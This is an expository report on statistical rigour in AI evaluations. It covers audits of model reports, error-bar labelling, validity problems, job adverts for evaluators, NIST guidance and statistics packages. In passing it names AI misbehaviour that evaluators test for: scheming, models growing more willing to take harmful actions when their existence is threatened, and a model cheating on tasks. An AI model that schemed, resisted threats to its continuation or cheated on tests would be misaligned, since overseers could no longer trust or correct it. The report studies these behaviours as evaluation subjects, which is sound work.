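Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, even partly. For instance, none stated which results would have changed its conclusion about the model's capabilities. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how results on several tests would combine into a higher or lower risk level. Without such a rule, a reader can't work out whether chance variation in one score could have changed the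 decision.

When a report omits the margin of error, outsiders can sometimes estimate it from the number of questions. The Claude Opus 4 report described a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons. If the questions were pass or fail and unrelated, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Reed and colleagues instead criticized the report for not including an example question, which left readers unable to tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan.

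Three reports on one kind of risk are a very small sample. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published too little to compare. The results therefore probably make the industry look better than it was in spring 2025. All three raters had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, though they published their reasons. STREAM did not yet exist when the developers wrote their reports, so they could not have followed it.

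Kaur examined whether readers can recover the counts behind a safety claim. In nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025, she found only one result with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents reported how strongly results on related prompts were correlated, which a reader would need to calculate an effective sample size. She calls this review preliminary and is developing the full audit separately.

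Even exact counts can leave out essential information. The Claude 2 model card reports 4 bad results in 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled and judged five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them, and Kaur points out that nobody can calculate it from the model card. If a prompt counted as bad when any of its five responses was worse than a refusal, there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 bad responses, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2%.

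In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Inderjeet Singh (2026) examined one claim from each of seven developers and found counts for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no denominator for Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft. The selection favoured early documents with zero or near-zero results, so it cannot show how common missing denominators are. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 0 of 13 hacking challenges, from which readers can calculate an upper bound of about 21% on its success rate at similar challenges. They cannot calculate a bound for Microsoft's reported 0% rate of self-harm content because it has no denominator, and the 0% may be a rounded figure.

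These three audits include no developer documents later than August 2025, so they cannot show how the same companies report on current models. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time.

A broader audit, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards and 24 reports by HELM, a public benchmarking project. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. These figures measure whether a reader can verify a claim, which is a wider question than whether it comes with an interval.

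Mahule's audit also shows how easy it is to overlook clusters. The 95% interval for the main figure, 33.5% to 42.8%, is almost exactly what the usual formula gives for 412 unrelated claims. But the claims come from 92 documents, and a developer that supports one claim carefully probably supports its others carefully too. If the correlation between claims in the same document were 0.3, which is only a guess, the interval would be about 31% to 45%. Well-supported claims would still be a minority, so the conclusion would hold.

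### Charts with one standard error

When developers do publish error bars, readers treat them as close to certain to contain the true value, argues Ian Arawjo, who studies AI evaluation at the Université de Montréal, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026). AI companies' charts often show one standard error on either side of a score. Under the normal approximation, such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, so in a chart of ten models, about three of the bars would miss it.

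Many charts also lack a clear label. The table lists his examples.

| Publisher | What it showed | How it labelled the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Error bars on recent benchmark results | "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" |
| Google DeepMind | Accuracy of a mathematics system, plus or minus a standard error | As standard errors |
| Scale AI | Average scores, plus or minus a number | No label, or only "range" on the full leaderboard |
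| Epoch AI | Standard errors in an interactive chart | As standard errors, but only in two of the views |
| METR | 95% confidence intervals for time horizons | Clearly, when the reader points at a result |

Anthropic's label describes how the error bars were computed, but Anthropic does not state whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals, or, if the latter, at what level. The phrase "within problems" may also mean that Anthropic resampled only the repeated runs of each problem. If so, the bars leave out the variation that comes from the choice of problems, which makes them suitable for benchmark accuracy but too narrow for generalized accuracy.

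Arawjo collected these examples mostly from his social media feed over about a month, so they show that the practice exists at prominent organisations but not how common it is. He also considers any error bars to be progress, since many developers publish only averages.

He proposes roughly doubling the error bars, which turns them into 95% confidence intervals. That is right for a reader who wants the plausible range of one model's score. It is less helpful for comparing two models, because the meaning of an overlap depends on whether they attempted the same tasks. The table shows the p-value for the difference between two models when their bars are equal in length and just touch.

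| Bars that just touch | Different tasks | Same tasks, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error on each side | 0.16 | 0.046 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

When two models are tested on different tasks, a small gap between their one-standard-error bars is weak evidence of a difference, as Arawjo warns. But the same gap roughly meets the usual standard of significance if the models are tested on the same tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. In Arawjo's opening example, GPT-5.5 appears to be the clear winner until he doubles the length of the bars and they overlap. He acknowledges in a footnote that the overlap doesn't show the models are tied. A chart of the paired differences would avoid this problem.

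Belia and colleagues concluded in 2005 that researchers in other fields misunderstand both confidence intervals and standard error bars. Arawjo cites their study for the finding that comparing 95% intervals by eye makes people too cautious. Readers can therefore see differences that aren't there when the bars are short and miss real ones when the bars are long. They can't correct for either error unless they know which kind of bar they are looking at.

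The shape of a chart may also mislead readers. Arawjo cites 2014 experiments by Correll and Gleicher on how people read ordinary bar charts with error bars. People judged values inside the bar to be more likely than values just above it, and tended to treat the end of an error bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. They drew more accurate conclusions from plots that faded out gradually. Arawjo proposes a version for AI evaluations that is solid across the 95% interval and fades to 20% opacity at the limits of the 99% interval and 2% at the limits of the 99.9% interval. He has not tested it on readers of AI evaluations, so its advantage is a reasonable guess based on the earlier experiments.

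Research conferences have allowed one-standard-error bars for some time. Under the conference checklist printed with *HelpBench* (2026), a test of the advice that models give on privacy and security, researchers may use such bars if they say so, though bars twice as long are preferable. They must also explain how they calculated the bars and whether these show a standard deviation or a standard error. The completed checklist for *HelpBench* cites standard deviations that describe how much the responses to each question varied. These are useful, but they don't measure the precision of an average. The paper also reports p-values for its comparisons, so it meets the requirement in another way. A survey that counted only completed checklists would miss this distinction.

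### What a missing interval shows about skill

These audits don't show whether evaluators know enough statistics, because the auditors read documents and did not test the people who wrote them. Reed and colleagues contacted the three companies, but only to check the ratings, not to find out why the reports lacked certain details.

A missing statistic is only weak evidence that a team lacks the skill to calculate it when skilled teams often omit it too. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all evaluation teams know how to calculate a clustered standard error, but 80% of those teams don't publish one, and none of the other teams do. A reader who finds no clustered standard error in a report should then raise the probability that the team lacks the skill from 50% to only 56%.

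Several omissions in the audits suggest that teams commonly leave out information that takes no statistical skill to report. Microsoft reported a 0% result without the number of outputs tested, which whoever calculated the figure must have known. Reed and colleagues list the number of questions in a benchmark among the details that developers could add by consulting its original paper, though any team that runs the benchmark already knows that number. Google DeepMind's team could calculate confidence intervals for the virology test but left out the human scores, which require no calculation.

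The o3 report is also uneven. For ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, OpenAI explained clearly that it had changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended. For the virology test, it named the format it used but did not discuss how the choice might affect the result. Since OpenAI evidently knew how to explain such a choice, a missing checklist, or different people writing different parts, seems a more likely cause than ignorance.

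Time pressure is another plausible cause. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write model reports on tight commercial schedules, with many internal teams and outside evaluators working quickly. Computing a confidence interval takes one line of code if the tasks are unrelated, but working out which tasks are related takes longer, and repeated runs take time and money.

Kaur disagrees that cost is much of an obstacle. She proposes a reporting form with 22 fields and says that laboratories already have all the necessary data when they run an evaluation. This is true of basic fields, such as the number of trials and the number of harmful outcomes, but doubtful for others. One field requires the testers' success rate against a model known to have the dangerous capability, which takes a separate experiment to measure. Another requires a comparison between the test prompts and each kind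 of real use, including attacks, although Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

A developer may have good reason to withhold the techniques it used to get the best performance from a model, or an example question about a dangerous pathogen. STREAM lets the developer show these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's confirmation instead. But it is hard to see how the standard error of an already published score could help an attacker, so confidentiality is a poor reason to omit it.

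Commercial incentives may also discourage companies from reporting intervals, since an interval can show that a headline lead could be due to chance. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier findings that some companies tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. These cases show that companies sometimes present results in ways that serve marketing, but they concern general capability claims, not safety tests, and none shows that a company removed an interval to protect a claim.

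A team may also have done the analysis and kept it private. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on 62 AI systems, cautions that developers' private evaluations may be much denser than the public record. Missing statistics therefore do not prove that a team lacked the skill to produce them, but readers still cannot use an unpublished analysis.

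Two of the four claims that lacked essential inputs in Singh's audit of compressed models are among the most-cited results in that field. This suggests that reviewers and readers seldom insist on the missing numbers, although citation counts don't measure statistical skill. If omissions carry no penalty, people who know the statistical methods have little reason to spend time applying them.

Mistakes in published statistics, such as those Miller found in Meta's Llama 3 report, are better evidence about evaluators' skill than omissions are, but they are still ambiguous. Testing evaluators directly would be more informative. For example, an examiner could give them the results of three runs of 40 related tasks, ask for a 95% interval, and check whether they treated the 120 results as independent.

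### Validity and elicitation

Other weaknesses in AI evaluations arguably matter more than missing error bars. A significance test is unnecessary when one model scores 90% and another 30% on a large suite. More importantly, error bars can't show that the tasks measure the wrong thing, or that the evaluators failed to bring out what the model can do.

OpenAI tested o3 on the multiple-choice version of the virology test, in which the model picks a single answer. The model scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling, hiding the improvement. A narrow interval around OpenAI's two scores would only have made readers more confident that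 nothing had changed. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when the o3 report came out.

Bean and colleagues found similar weaknesses in many benchmarks. Some reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition whose writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because students take it without calculators. A high score would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Adding more AIME questions would narrow the confidence interval around the score but would not fix this problem. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

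Their sampling figures are an even bigger problem for anyone who recommends standard errors as the first remedy. The usual interval for generalized accuracy assumes random sampling, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used it for any of their tasks. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. The interval still gives a useful minimum for the uncertainty, but the true error could be considerably larger.

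Poor elicitation can do as much damage. A model's score depends on the prompt, the tools it has and how much computing power it can use for each answer. If evaluators set these badly, they will underestimate the model, however often they repeat the test. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, where underestimating is the more serious error. None of the three model reports described the set-up fully enough for Reed and colleagues to judge whether better elicitation would have changed the results.

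These points justify checking a test's validity before refining its intervals, but not leaving the intervals out. Whether a gap is "large" depends on the number of tasks, and intuition is unreliable here. Suppose two equally good models get different results on a quarter of tasks. On a suite of 50 tasks with one run each, their scores would differ by at least 10 percentage points about 20% of the time.

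Evidence about validity also needs statistics, because a critic who wants to show that one test format is better than another first has to rule out chance. The improvement from 35% to 44% on the harder virology test is the reason for thinking that the easier format hid something. In an unpaired analysis, a 9-point difference is 2.3 standard errors from zero on a test of 300 questions, but only 1.3 on a test of 100.

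There is also little sign that researchers neglected statistics because they were busy with validity. In Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4% of papers presented some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, compared with the 16% that included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Almost half of the papers therefore presented no evidence of validity. The easiest statistical improvements, such as publishing the number of tasks, the number of runs and a correctly labelled interval, take almost no time away from improving task design.

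Uncertain scores and mismatched tests can affect the same decision. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six tests, the model outperformed the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Whether it had reached expert level on the other three depends on how wide the margins are. But on the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini, so that comparison would be unfair no matter how precise the scores were.

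## What employers ask of evaluation staff

Job adverts show which skills employers thought important enough to name. In a sample of 15 adverts for evaluation work from 2024 to 2026, five required statistics and ten did not mention it.

### Fifteen adverts

AISI and METR each placed six of the adverts, and NIST, Epoch AI and Apollo Research each placed one. Epoch AI studies trends in AI, and Apollo Research tests whether models scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). Nine adverts are from 2026, three from 2025 and three from 2024, counting undated ones under the year of a surviving copy.

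The coding rule has three categories:

- **Required:** the employer's main list of qualifications includes the word "statistics" or "statistical", or names a statistical method.
- **Desirable:** such words appear only among the optional extras.
- **Absent:** they appear in neither list.

Phrases such as "quantitative analysis" don't count as asking for statistics, because they could mean anything from reading a chart to fitting a mixed model. A practical test means a work test, a take-home test or a technical assessment. The table covers only complete adverts, which leaves out Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Job boards often carry only extracts, which can show that an employer wants statistics but not that it doesn't, so counting them would inflate the share of employers that do.

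| Type of role | Adverts | Statistics required | Desirable | Absent | Specific method named | Practical test mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician or data analyst | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Researcher, studies of people | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Researcher, tests of AI models | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Engineer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The 15 adverts are a convenience sample, so the counts cannot show how common such requirements are across the field. Twelve come from two employers, and none come from CAISI, Google DeepMind or the EU AI Office. Even if the sample were random, five adverts out of 15 would give a 95% Wilson interval from 15% to 58%. Adverts also don't show what interviews test.

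### Which jobs call for statistics

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sets its most specific requirement for one of its most junior posts. Its *Research Assistant* advert (2026) is for a six-month contract on a team that studies how AI influences people's attitudes and behaviour. AISI suggests the post for recent master's graduates and early PhD students, but requires "strong knowledge of advanced statistical modelling methods", such as multilevel or mixed regression. The team runs large randomised trials, which people trained in psychology or social science would expect to analyse this way. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, also asked for "advanced statistical analysis" in an undated advert for computational social scientists.

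The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advert, which closed less than three weeks after the one for the research assistant, requires Python and experience in data engineering, machine learning or web development. It doesn't mention statistics, although the engineer might design and run model evaluations. The engineer would join the Societal Impacts team, which also studies people's interactions with AI, and work with research scientists, who may do the analysis themselves.

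The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also required statistics for a post that tests only models. Its *Research Scientist CAST Propensity* advert (2025) is for a project on models' tendency to cause harm, including whether they consistently become more willing to take harmful actions when their existence is threatened. Answering that question requires separating a consistent effect from the variation between scenarios. AISI asked for knowledge of statistical inference and three years in a quantitative research discipline, but did not name a method.

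The AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for statistics expertise, such as power calculations, when recruiting researchers across its workstreams, but its advert for the *Misuse Red Team* (2026) lists no statistical skills. The advert lists research experience with language models, publications in leading machine-learning venues and the ability to write clean research code. These criteria suit the job of finding attacks, but are less suited to cases where testers find nothing and have to say how much reassurance that provides.

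The omission is harder to explain in the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert (2026) for the Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests of AI remain reliable as models become harder to oversee. The team's scientists design experiments and conduct "rigorous analyses". One possible project is a benchmark that compares how easily misbehaviour can be detected from the reasoning of different developers' models. Ranking models on such a benchmark requires paired comparisons and a correction for making many of them.

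METR did not name statistics in any of its six adverts. In 2024, it wanted research engineers with experience of Python or machine-learning research, and of using language models. It came closer in its advert for a research scientist that year, where it wanted someone who could tell "signal vs noise" and whose written research dealt carefully with validity, confounders and overfitting. By April 2025, METR was looking for people to design tasks and check them against the performance of human experts. It asked for a strong publication record in machine learning or several years of solving hard problems in the field. The nearest phrase to statistics in its *Senior Software Engineer* advert, also online by then, is "efficient data analysis".

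In March, METR (2026) advertised for an engineer to run its cloud computing, a job that requires little statistics, and for a general researcher. In what appears to be an earlier version of the research advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR wanted researchers who "reliably notice important but subtle methodological limitations". It later narrowed the post to running evaluations and dropped that line.

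By August, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* advert described a job running models, designing graphs and writing conclusions for model reports and regulators. The advert required software engineering, speed and close attention to detail, but listed good judgement about which plots are informative and which analyses are worth running only as a "nice to have". The person in this job may decide whether a chart has error bars and what they show, so METR would do better to require some statistics.

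A job may require statistics even if its advert doesn't mention it. In a 2025 advert for a senior researcher, METR listed improving its time-horizon metric as a possible early project. The metric is based on statistical work, so improving it well would require statistical skill, whether or not the advert used the word.

Apollo Research's advert *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)* (2026) is a borderline case. Apollo wanted people who are comfortable with quantitative analysis and can "extract signal from large, messy datasets", but did not require a formal background. A looser coding rule would count both this advert and METR's 2024 advert for a research scientist as requiring statistics, raising the total from five to seven.

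Epoch AI made the clearest demand for statistical skill, for a job analysing trends in AI rather than running tests. In its *Senior Researcher, Data Insights* advert, online by May 2025, it asks for familiarity with hierarchical modelling and for applicants who "have opinions on when and how to use it". This tests skill better than a list of methods does, because choosing a statistical model is usually harder than running the software.

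None of the 15 adverts mentions confidence intervals, clustered standard errors or paired comparisons, which evaluators need far more often than hierarchical models. Only one mentions power calculations. These omissions matter more for the general posts, where an applicant could reasonably conclude that the job involves no statistics, than for the specialist posts, where they hardly matter because anyone who can fit a hierarchical model should know the simpler methods or learn them quickly.

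### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic listed statistics differently in two adverts for the same job. In January 2026, its main criteria for research engineers who build model evaluations included experience with statistical analysis, and it counted a background in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, as a plus. In April, in *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*, it listed "background in statistics and experimental design" among the "nice to haves", though it still described the job as producing "clear, defensible metrics" that leadership and the public can rely on. Two adverts are not enough to show that Anthropic lowered its standards. It may have wanted a different mix of people, or someone may have just rewritten the text.

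Anthropic's safety tests also rely heavily on engineers. Its 2025 advert for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* described the team behind the evaluations for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety thresholds, as engineers who build automated systems to test whether models are safe to release. A job board's summary of the requirements for another Anthropic post that year, *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team*, lists Python, distributed systems and fast experiments with models, but no statistics. This is weak evidence because the summary may have omitted some requirements.

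In 2026, OpenAI wanted "strong statistical reasoning and rigor in experimental design" for research on safety in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, though that job is not mainly about evaluation. OpenAI has also advertised a data science post, *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, on its Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks from its models. Having a separate post suggests that OpenAI leaves at least some of the team's analysis to specialists.

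### Selection after the advert

Employers can test for statistical skill without advertising for it. METR's *Careers* page lists a coding screen, take-home work tests, technical interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, though not every applicant goes through all of them. Its *Research Stream Lead* advert (2025) says that METR evaluates candidates primarily through paid work tests. If a work test included realistic results to analyse, METR would learn more about an applicant's statistical skill than it could from a CV. But METR does not describe the content of the tests, and a coding screen might contain no statistics.

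Four of the 15 adverts mention a practical test: METR's general research advert and AISI's adverts for its propensity, red-team and transparency posts. Of these four posts, only the propensity post requires statistics. The adverts for the other four posts that require statistics do not indicate whether or how the employer checks applicants' statistical skills.

Employers differ in how strictly they treat their listed requirements. AISI encourages people who may not meet all its criteria to apply for the research assistant post, and Epoch AI does the same for its senior researcher post. NIST, however, invites only candidates who meet every requirement.

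### Statistics for everyone or for specialists

An employer can expect every evaluator to know statistics, or it can hire a few specialists to support the rest. NIST clearly took the second approach in 2026, when it advertised for a statistician with a PhD to work on its tests of generative AI. The work would initially cover methods of watermarking, which hide a mark in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. The statistician would lead the analysis and build a tool to show policymakers the effects of stricter or looser compliance thresholds. The required methods include experimental design, Bayesian modelling and several measures of how well a detector separates two kinds of content.

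AISI has a specialist Science of Evaluation team, but it also expected the researcher on its propensity project to choose and apply statistical methods. METR may divide the work similarly, since the engineers it advertised for in 2024 would collaborate with "evaluation science researchers" on a robust procedure.

Specialists can take on work that few engineers could do safely, such as checking a hierarchical Bayesian model. They can also keep methods consistent, so that teams in the same organisation calculate error bars the same way. Requiring advanced statistics of every hire would also leave an employer with far fewer candidates who can build agent software quickly.

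The arrangement fails when the specialist first sees the data after the team has finalized the suite. In the earlier example of 40 tasks in eight clusters, the margin of error was plus or minus 26 points. A specialist who joins then can calculate that margin correctly but can't reduce it without new clusters. If the team had consulted the specialist earlier, it could have written two tasks in each of 20 clusters, and the margin would have been 19 points.

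Lost data cause a similar problem. No statistician could recover the task-by-task results that Zhuang and colleagues did not save. Data that look complete can also mislead a specialist. Someone who received only a table of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes and failures would not have known how much METR's estimate depended on its treatment of cheating.

In 2024, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Statistical and Evaluation Analyst* to help researchers design randomised trials and advise them on how to record evaluation results so that they could be analysed later. AISI wanted experience with multivariate regression and power calculations, but did not consider a background in AI essential. The analyst would also help manage an evaluation of AISI's own activities, which is different from testing models and would leave less time for supporting researchers.

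The analyst may also lack authority. AISI offered this analyst between £38,860 and £42,765 a year, while its propensity post in 2025 offered between £65,000 and £145,000, though the adverts are from different years. An analyst on the lower salary may find it difficult to tell a senior researcher that a finished task suite needs rebuilding. Other staff also need to understand the analysis well enough to maintain it if the specialist leaves. NIST's post, for example, lasts one year, with an option to renew.

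When every evaluator knows some statistics, whoever writes the tasks can notice that several depend on the same passage, and whoever writes the code knows to save each run. Nobody has to wait for an analyst, which matters for tests just before a release. Apollo's advert calls this work "very fast paced".

Requiring "some statistics" may not be enough. An evaluator who has learned only the usual formula for a confidence interval can apply it to repeated runs or related tasks and publish an interval that is much too narrow. Colleagues with the same training would probably miss the mistake. Requiring more advanced knowledge from everyone would be expensive, and people who spend most of their time keeping agents running would leave much of it unused.

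The adverts don't show which arrangement produces better evaluations. A mixture seems best for most teams. Everyone who designs or runs tests should know enough to recognise related tasks, save complete results and realise when a problem is beyond them. A specialist should then review the plan before the team finalises the test suite, and the analysis before publication. The first review is probably more valuable, because a team can easily redo a faulty calculation but may have no time to write new tasks.

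A very small team with no specialist can ask an outside statistician to review the plan. It should choose designs it can analyse correctly, such as unrelated tasks with a fixed number of runs each.

### Skills by role

The matches in this table are editorial judgements, not any employer's standard. In a small team, one person may hold several of these roles.

| Role | Statistical skills needed | When to involve a specialist |
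|---|---|---|
| Task designer | Define the population that the tasks represent; spot related tasks and spread them over many clusters; explain how the tasks were selected | Before fixing the number of tasks, or if clusters are unavoidable |
| Evaluation engineer | Save every run with its task, cluster, model version and settings; record crashes and suspected cheating separately from ordinary failures; give compared models the same conditions | If runs are missing, or a change in the set-up affects only some of them |
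| Analyst | Choose and calculate intervals; average runs within tasks; make paired comparisons and correct for multiple ones; plan sample sizes; check a fitted model | For hierarchical models, very few clusters, or results close to a safety threshold |
| Report writer | State the numbers of tasks and runs; label error bars; avoid presenting benchmark accuracy as generalized accuracy, or "not significant" as "no difference" | Before publishing a claim that one model is better than another, or just as good |
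| Team lead | Decide in advance the smallest difference that matters and what to do if the result is unresolved; divide the budget between tasks and runs; ask what an interval leaves out | At the planning stage of any test that will inform a release decision |

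## Courses, guidance and software

A new evaluator can learn these statistical skills from courses, official guidance, tutorials and free software. Much of the material is recent. NIST published its draft guidance on automated tests in January 2026, and Chandrahas's evalci library dates from July.

### Courses

ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, includes material on evaluations. *Designing language model evaluations*, week nine of the unofficial study companion arena-in-12-weeks, covers sections 3.1 and 3.2 of that material. Learners turn a research question into an evaluation plan and build a dataset to test it. They also learn 14 terms, such as "threat model", a realistic scenario in which an AI capability or tendency leads to harm.

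Design is a sensible place to start, and a threat model also helps with the statistics because it defines the population of tasks the score should represent. But someone who designs a good dataset can still analyse the results badly. Anyone choosing a course should check that it covers uncertainty intervals for small test suites, repeated runs, clustered data, paired comparisons and statistical power.

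A course's exercises are a better guide to what it teaches than its headings. A heading such as "Analysing results" could cover all five topics, or only an average and a bar chart. A course that teaches clusters properly should at some point give learners related tasks without telling them the tasks are related, as happens at work.

A certificate of completion doesn't show that someone has learned these skills. Course organisers could measure learning by giving students an unfamiliar results file to analyse before the course, another at the end and a third some months later. Asking students how confident they feel would be a poor substitute, because they can make mistakes without noticing. For example, someone who treats repeated runs as separate tasks gets a confidence interval that is too narrow, but no error message.

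### Official guidance

NIST wrote its draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or independently test AI systems. The practices are voluntary. The third of its three parts covers analysis and reporting:

- **Practice 3.1, statistical analysis:** evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST separates the randomness in a model's answers from the variation due to the choice of tasks. It also warns that the analysis may not account for other influences, such as the format of the prompt.
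- **Practice 3.2, sharing details and data:** evaluators should consider publishing the result for each task as well as the averages. NIST describes the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.
- **Practice 3.3, qualified claims:** evaluators should state the limits of what their results support.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. This requirement is right for any claim about how reliably a model performs, but too strict for a team that only wants average accuracy and has plenty of unused tasks to run instead.

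NIST accepted comments on the draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. The international guide that NAAIMES published in July still linked to the draft, which suggests NIST had not finalised it by then. Anyone citing AI 800-2 should check whether a final version has replaced the draft. In November, NIST opened a separate draft for comment until 22 February 2027, announcing it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a task.

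The NAAIMES guide builds on AI 800-2 and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. NAAIMES advises them to run each task several times and, where possible, to use a power calculation to choose the number of tasks. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the guide's completion coincided with a meeting in Seoul, where AISI also showed its new Engineering Playbook.

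It also tells them to keep full logs, with the model version, provider, code version and settings, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. Without the labels, a later analyst can't tell a planned final run from the best of twenty trial runs.

Interpreting results is outside the scope of NAAIMES. An evaluator who follows the guide will have a standard error and good records, but will need other guidance to decide whether one model is better than another. The guide also leaves open which practices a team with little money should prioritize. Saving the result of every run is a strong candidate because it costs almost nothing.

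### Tutorials

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial from the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, teaches basic statistical analysis by reanalysing a published paper. This is a good format for beginners, who can compare the paper's conclusions with those its data support.

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an article from the 2026 conference, surveys existing research and introduces no new methods. It lists sources of variation that newcomers may overlook, including differences in hardware and in the agent's environment, and covers methods from ordinary error bars to Bayesian models. It is more useful as an overview of the subject than as a first lesson.

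Ian Arawjo, who wrote *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, is building an online guide called Stats for Evals. It will support its examples with simulations and include code, mostly for evalstats, the Python package he is developing alongside it. Learners can start working quickly with a guide tied to a package, but they may mistake the package's defaults for general rules. For example, Arawjo's article recommends 95% intervals, while evalstats reports 99% intervals by default.

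### What the software calculates

Many evaluators will first encounter standard errors in Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. Its standard-error function treats tasks as unrelated unless the evaluator names the field that identifies clusters of related tasks. When a team runs each task several times, Inspect by default averages each task's runs before calculating the standard error, which is the correct order.

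The bayes_evals package provides the Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small evaluation suites. evalstats uses this package to compare pass-or-fail scores. The table compares evalstats (version 0.2.0) with Chandrahas's description of evalci.

| | evalstats | evalci |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Table of prompt template, input and score; run and grader are optional | Table of task, model and score; category and run number are optional |
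| Comparing pass-or-fail scores | Bayesian interval and McNemar test | McNemar, sign-flip or bootstrap test, with a bootstrap interval |
| Comparing other scores | Bootstrap that smooths the data | Sign-flip or bootstrap test, with a bootstrap interval |
| Confidence level in its examples | 99% | 95% |
| Correction for many comparisons | Benjamini-Hochberg, unless the user changes it | Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg |
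| Repeated runs | Resamples inputs, then runs, if there are at least three runs | Resamples whole tasks, if the user chooses the clustered function |
| Related tasks | No cluster column | Resamples whole clusters, if the user identifies them |

These choices can change what a user concludes. In the earlier comparison on 100 tasks, model A led by 10 points and the McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.041. A 99% interval for that lead would run from about −1 to +21, so a user of evalstats could see a significant p-value next to an interval that includes zero. The two results are consistent, because the p-value is below 0.05 but above 0.01, the threshold that corresponds to a 99% interval, but a beginner might think the program had contradicted itself.

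When inputs are run repeatedly, evalstats produces intervals that are somewhat too wide. It draws inputs at random, then draws runs at random within each input. Each input's average already includes random variation from its runs, so the second step counts some of that variation twice. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, with three runs per input, the interval would be about 13% too wide. This errs on the side of caution, but it could lead a team to pay for more inputs than it needs.

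The basic sample-size formula in evalci ignores pairing. It gives a sample size of about 350 tasks for detecting a lead of 70% over 60% with 80% power. A paired test would need only about 150 if the models disagreed on 20% of tasks, as they did in the example above. Chandrahas provides a simulation that allows for correlated results, but warns that its correlation setting is only a rough guide.

Users also have to know how a program produced its p-values. In Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine models on MMLU, all five significant gaps between neighbours in the ranking had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, although the gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6.2 points. The smallest p-value that 10,000 random reshuffles can give is about 0.0001, and the correction for 36 comparisons multiplies that by 36, giving 0.0036. The p-values are therefore identical because of the number of reshuffles and the correction,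 not because the evidence for the five gaps is equally strong.

Two other packages focus on comparisons. *abeval* reads two result files, runs a paired test and helps users plan sample sizes. Its documentation opens with an example in which a new prompt scores 76.5% and an old one scores 63.5%. According to the documentation, much smaller gaps are pure noise on 200 items. The 13-point gap is convincing because it is 2.9 standard errors from zero even in an unpaired analysis.

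*paired-eval* labels results as "significant", "bounded null", "uninformative" or "powerless". For a bounded null, it also states how large an effect the data rule out. This makes it harder for a user to mistake a weak test for evidence that two models are equal.

### Whether software makes the knowledge unnecessary

The evalstats documentation invites users to "just throw us your data and we'll run the stats". It says people report bare averages because they lack the time, tools or knowledge to do better. Chandrahas places more emphasis on the lack of tools, arguing that most researchers left out paired tests because they had to program them by hand. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* says the tools already exist but adoption is uneven.

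None of the three supports its explanation with data on evaluators. A lack of tools is a weak explanation for missing Wilson intervals and McNemar tests, because each takes one line of code in SciPy. It is a better explanation for missing clustered intervals and for difficulty reading the logs of different evaluation programs, because both tasks take more work.

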